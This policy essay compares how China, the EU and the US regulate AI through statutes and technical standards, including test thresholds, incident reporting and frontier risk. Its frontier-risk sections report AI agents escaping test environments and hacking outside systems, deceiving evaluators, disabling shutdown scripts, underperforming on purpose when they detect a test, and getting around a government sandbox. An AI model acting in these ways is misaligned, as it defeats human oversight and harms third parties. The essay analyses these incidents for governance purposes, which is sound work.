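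The company can ignore the AI RMF without any federal penalty, but the framework acquires consequences in roundabout ways.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as developing an AI system intended to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the generative AI profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework.

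Under the Texas act, following the NIST framework does not excuse a violation that somebody else uncovers first, though the act also protects companies that find violations through testing or user feedback. The act refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so any changes NIST makes also apply in Texas. Colorado passed a law with a related defence in 2024 but postponed its effective date in 2025.

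Contracts are a second route. A bank that buys the chatbot for its call centre can require the company to follow the AI RMF. If the company doesn't, the bank can end the contract or claim damages. But the bank has to notice the breach, and neither side has to tell the public about it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A company that falsely advertises that it follows the AI RMF could face a charge of deception. This risk gives companies a reason not to mention the framework at all. China does not allow this silence, because it requires firms to disclose which standards they follow.

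In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

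A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company broke the law. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. It seeks an order instead, and can ask for civil penalties if the company later violates that order. Still, the subpoenas show that a US agency doesn't need an AI statute, or any reference to NIST, to compel the largest AI companies to answer questions about safety.

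### Do numbers make a standard enforceable?

China's standards look like the most enforceable of the three because they set numbers. A model that scores 87% on the output test fails, so nobody needs to debate what "safe" means. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness (the ability to keep working despite errors or unusual inputs). A standard that repeated this phrase without a threshold would leave an inspector with little to measure. EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, deals with procedures. The AI RMF doesn't set thresholds either. A hospital could find that its sepsis model misses a third of cases, record the result, accept the risk and still have followed the framework.

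The argument works well for content labels, which a regulator can check without the company's help. It works less well for chatbot behaviour, because the company prepares much of the test. Under GB/T 45654-2025, the provider builds the question bank. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and its test method does not require the examiner to use different ones. A 90% score means much less if the questions are easy or familiar than if they are hard and new. As Sheehan describes, CAC officials have years of experience in designing tests and reviewing results, so they need not accept a company's score without question, but the protection then comes more from their judgement than from the score.

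Eight of the 31 risks in the test fall under violations of "socialist core values", including harm to the national image and threats to national unity, so an accurate answer about a political event could count as a failure. These eight risks also include terrorism, violence and pornography, and together they account for at least 400 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. Most of the other risks concern matters that European and American regulators also care about, such as discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870 questions, which could make the test more or less political.

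CSET's translators find it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. The standard requires a company to reassess its model after an important update, but leaves that assessment to the company itself.

The Chinese tests seem to get their force more from the registration requirement than from the pass marks. A company could ignore a 90% threshold if NIST added one to the AI RMF, but it would still need the CAC's acceptance before launch even if the CAC removed the threshold from its tests. It would just have less idea of what would satisfy the CAC. The pass marks mainly help companies prepare and help officials in different provinces treat them alike.

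Thresholds limit an official's discretion, but not by much. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice gives the number of services that completed registration, but not the number that failed or withdrew. Without published refusals and reasons, an outsider can't tell whether a company fell short of a threshold or displeased an official in some other way. Interviews let regulators settle in days a problem that might take a court years, and a small firm may well prefer a warning to a lawsuit, but they also leave little for other companies to learn from.

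In the EU, the Commission must give a provider of a general-purpose model its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps slow enforcement, and a company facing a €300 million fine has good reason to use all of them. The Court's public rulings also clarify vague phrases, so the EU's rules may become more precise through cases even if its standards never contain many numbers. A Chinese company can also ask for an official review of a penalty or challenge it in court, but it will need the same regulator's acceptance for its next model.

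## Whether each system reaches the most severe risks of advanced AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of a cybersecurity exercise and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A United Nations scientific panel reviewed the incident in its first thematic brief. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, the agents deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating without any human telling them to. The escape happened during a test, so an inspection of a finished product would probably have missed it.

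Loss of human control is one of the frontier risks, the most severe dangers of the most capable models. The others that governments name most often are help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and large cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* divides loss of control into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The July escape was far from strict loss of control because people stopped it. A rule on frontier risk has to cover developers before they release a model as well as after.

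### China: detailed warnings and few tests

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, each more specific about frontier risk than the last. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces the first version in English. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 treated loss of control in that version as a possibility that nobody could rule out, in which a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

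The second version added the danger that terrorists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 proposed that developers keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data and build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing actual incidents. A box in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) summarises industry reports about individual models. Some did not stop when a user tried to shut them down, and edited or disabled the shutdown script to finish their task. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores and broke into real systems outside it. TC260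 warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that people should watch whether this outpaces their ability to foresee and control it. TC260 also calls for active study of consensus norms on catastrophic risk, but does not say what those norms would require or who would have to follow them.

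Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow, as Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its practical effect therefore depends on whether TC260 or a ministry turns its warnings into tests. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) mistakenly presents version 3.0 as a mandate.

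Sheehan and Singer expected China to do this much faster than the US would with NIST's framework. They pointed out that TC260 had drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and that some of those standards, on content labelling, were already in effect. Progress on frontier risk has been slower:

- None of the 31 risks in the registration test is loss of control, and the test does not measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon.
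- TC260's practice guide on responding to AI emergencies, from September 2025, does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.
- In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, as AI Safety in China noted.
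- In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began to recruit partners for another benchmark. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, it will cover 31 risks under headings such as content safety, fairness and privacy. The number matches the registration test, which suggests that the two lists overlap heavily.

More Chinese standards on severe risks may follow. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee has since proposed eight standards on agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The draft standard on grading risks could also help, since it includes a system's autonomy among the factors for developers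 to consider. For now, no Chinese standard appears to require developers to pass a frontier-risk test before release.

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) refers to Claude Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. The title is right that China has a release gate, since the CAC can already block a public chatbot before release, which no US agency can do. However, the CAC's test is not designed to detect hacking ability.

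Article 2 of China's 2023 generative AI measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures would therefore not cover such a model if it escaped from a Chinese laboratory, although general laws against hacking would still apply. Ethics rules that ten government bodies issued in April 2026 partly fill this gap by requiring companies, universities and institutes to have a committee review AI projects before they start. How much protection this provides will depend on what the committees look for, and the supporting standards have not yet been issued.

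It is also unclear how much weight Chinese leaders give these risks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", but contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether he had in mind a model that pursues its own goals. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the incidents of July 2026.

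### The European Union: a statute and a code, without a standard

The EU addresses frontier risk in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would.

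These duties are general, and no harmonised standard specifies them further, because JTC 21 is working only on high-risk systems. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

A company that signs this chapter commits to examining four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines levels of risk and decides in advance which it will accept. It tests the model, compares the results with those levels, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including any case in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that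 make it work) to an outside computer.

Each company sets its own limits under this scheme, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. But each must justify its limits to an office that can demand more information and, since August 2026, impose fines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

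The Commission faced a difficult first case soon after it gained its enforcement powers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

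Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Read literally, this means a company could lose control of an unreleased model and have no obligations to the AI Office under the Act. However, the preamble calls for providers to manage systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and assessing a model before release makes little sense if a provider's duties begin only at release. The exemption is also a weaker defence if the model that escaped was already on the market. No court has settled whether the EU's frontier rules cover the period when these incidents happened.

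### The United States: voluntary federal testing and binding state laws

NIST's voluntary texts mention frontier risk. The AI RMF advises organisations to safely stop developing and using a system when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile lists 12 risks. The first is information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the list does not include loss of control.

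The US government's direct knowledge of frontier models comes mainly from CAISI. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major models before and after release. This lets government specialists test what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and tell the developer about weaknesses. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day testing period before release. Developers that take part can still release their models regardless of what the testers find.

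Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding this testing is. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. Keeping test questions about weapons secret may be sensible, but other laboratories can't adopt an unpublished framework as a standard. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the US and China also both lack a government structure that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security.

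In the United States, binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

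California's law also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Whether the Hugging Face intrusion counts as a critical incident under SB 53 depends on the law's definitions. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Separately, an incident can count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July escape might qualify on this second ground, since a cybersecurity exercise is not obviously a test of deception, but a company could argue that the increase in risk was too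 small.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar in scope. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires approval before release.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI safety bill before Congress. That bill was still pending in early December and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless it passes first.

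### The case for leaving frontier risk to standards

Sheehan and Singer call the measurement of AI safety a relatively immature field, in China and elsewhere, and CAICT wrote in January 2026 that defences were still exploratory and that testing was becoming harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies unsettled problems and the bodies that could address them, from developers to regulators. If nobody knows which test detects a dangerous model, a legislature that writes a specific test into law will probably choose a poor one.

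This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but not to prefer standards in general, because a standards committee also needs a method that works. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, a pass mark is unreliable in either a law or a standard.

Methods also change every year, and a technical text is supposed to be easier to replace than a law. TC260's three frameworks in three years support this, but EU legislators amended the AI Act faster than JTC 21 wrote its first standard. TC260 could move quickly partly because its framework is not binding, so companies had less reason to fight over its wording.

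Experts and companies know the most about frontier models. Companies devised many of the methods in use, such as capability thresholds, which commit a developer to stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds companies' safety frameworks agile and well suited to frontier AI, but notes that they often leave basic matters unstated, such as why a threshold was set at a particular level. Companies also know more than outsiders partly because they withhold information. Their knowledge is a reason to have them help write the tests, but they have a commercial interest in releasing their models, which is why they shouldn't decide alone what counts as safe.

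### The case for statute

Only a law can make an unwilling company reveal what happened in its laboratory, stop a release or pay a penalty. A contract can impose similar duties on the companies that sign it, but it gives no rights to the public, who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The July escape became known because the companies chose to disclose it. A company that expected lawsuits or a falling share price might have kept quiet, and a voluntary standard would not have forced it to disclose the escape.

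CFG, a Brussels think tank, wants strict risk thresholds for advanced AI to be set before a disaster happens. For comparison, its *Establishing AI risk thresholds* notes that Congress passed a law on the safety of federally owned dams in 1978, only after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked the UN Security Council for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

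Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will escape, though, the way engineers can calculate the load on a dam. A licensing office would face the same immature science as a standards committee, and might refuse safe models or approve dangerous ones. This objection is weaker against disclosure duties. Even if nobody agrees on why a company's agents broke into another firm, the company can report that they did, and such reports would improve the science. The case for statute therefore seems strongest for incident reporting and access for outside testers, and weakest for fixed technical limits.

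### China's debate over an AI law

Chinese scholars are having a similar argument. Groups at the China University of Political Science and Law and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) have each drafted a comprehensive AI law. According to a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, both drafts set special requirements for systems above a certain size and exempted some open-source AI. In early 2026 both groups put more weight on extreme risks. CASS proposed that developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) should monitor and assess them throughout their life and take technical measures against a catastrophic loss of control.

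A third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026 that would set principles and leave the details to later regulations. The same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, which would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan, who led one of the earlier drafts, has defended a gradual approach in which legislators add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road safety law. This resembles the "small, fast, flexible" argument for narrow regulations.

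China's gradual approach works well for driverless cars, because road law already has a regulator and a definition of harm. It suits frontier risk less well, because a model that can write a cyberattack, explain a pathogen and evade its operators belongs to no single sector, and each ministry could reasonably leave it to another. The AI clause that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law illustrates the difficulty, since it created no new duties for developers. A Chinese foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but gave no date for a law.

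### Combining the two, and the problem of open weights

Many people reply that there is no need to choose between law and standards, because a law can impose the duty while standards supply the method. California's SB 53 does this loosely. It requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their published frameworks, so a better standard can raise expectations without a new vote. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that legislation now also uses company frameworks as a source and a point of reference.

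Combining a binding law with an independent standard works only if both exist. If no independent standard covers frontier risk, a law that refers to best practice refers mostly to what companies already do. The EU's code reduces this problem because outside experts wrote it. China has the opposite problem, because its experts have described the dangers in detail but no binding rule requires developers to act on their findings.

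Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control under both approaches. When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it can change or withdraw the model for every user. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove the safeguards of an open model and that nobody can repair all the copies. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety mechanisms. The Commission could order a provider to take an open model off the EU market, but copies would remain on thousands of private computers.

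Openness has safety benefits too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the July intrusion after more restricted US models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times. In 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing an agreement with the company. But in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British government testing sandbox, which suggests that open models raise the same worries about control as closed ones.

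Regulators' best chance to act on an open model is before its release. The AI Act reflects this in part by exempting open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent Chinese centre to assess open models and sort them by capability and how far they could spread. The most capable would be classed as models that could pose serious threats in malicious hands. China has not adopted the plan and seems unwilling to restrict openness in general. In October 2026 Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that the country's new export controls on AI would not end the release of open weights.
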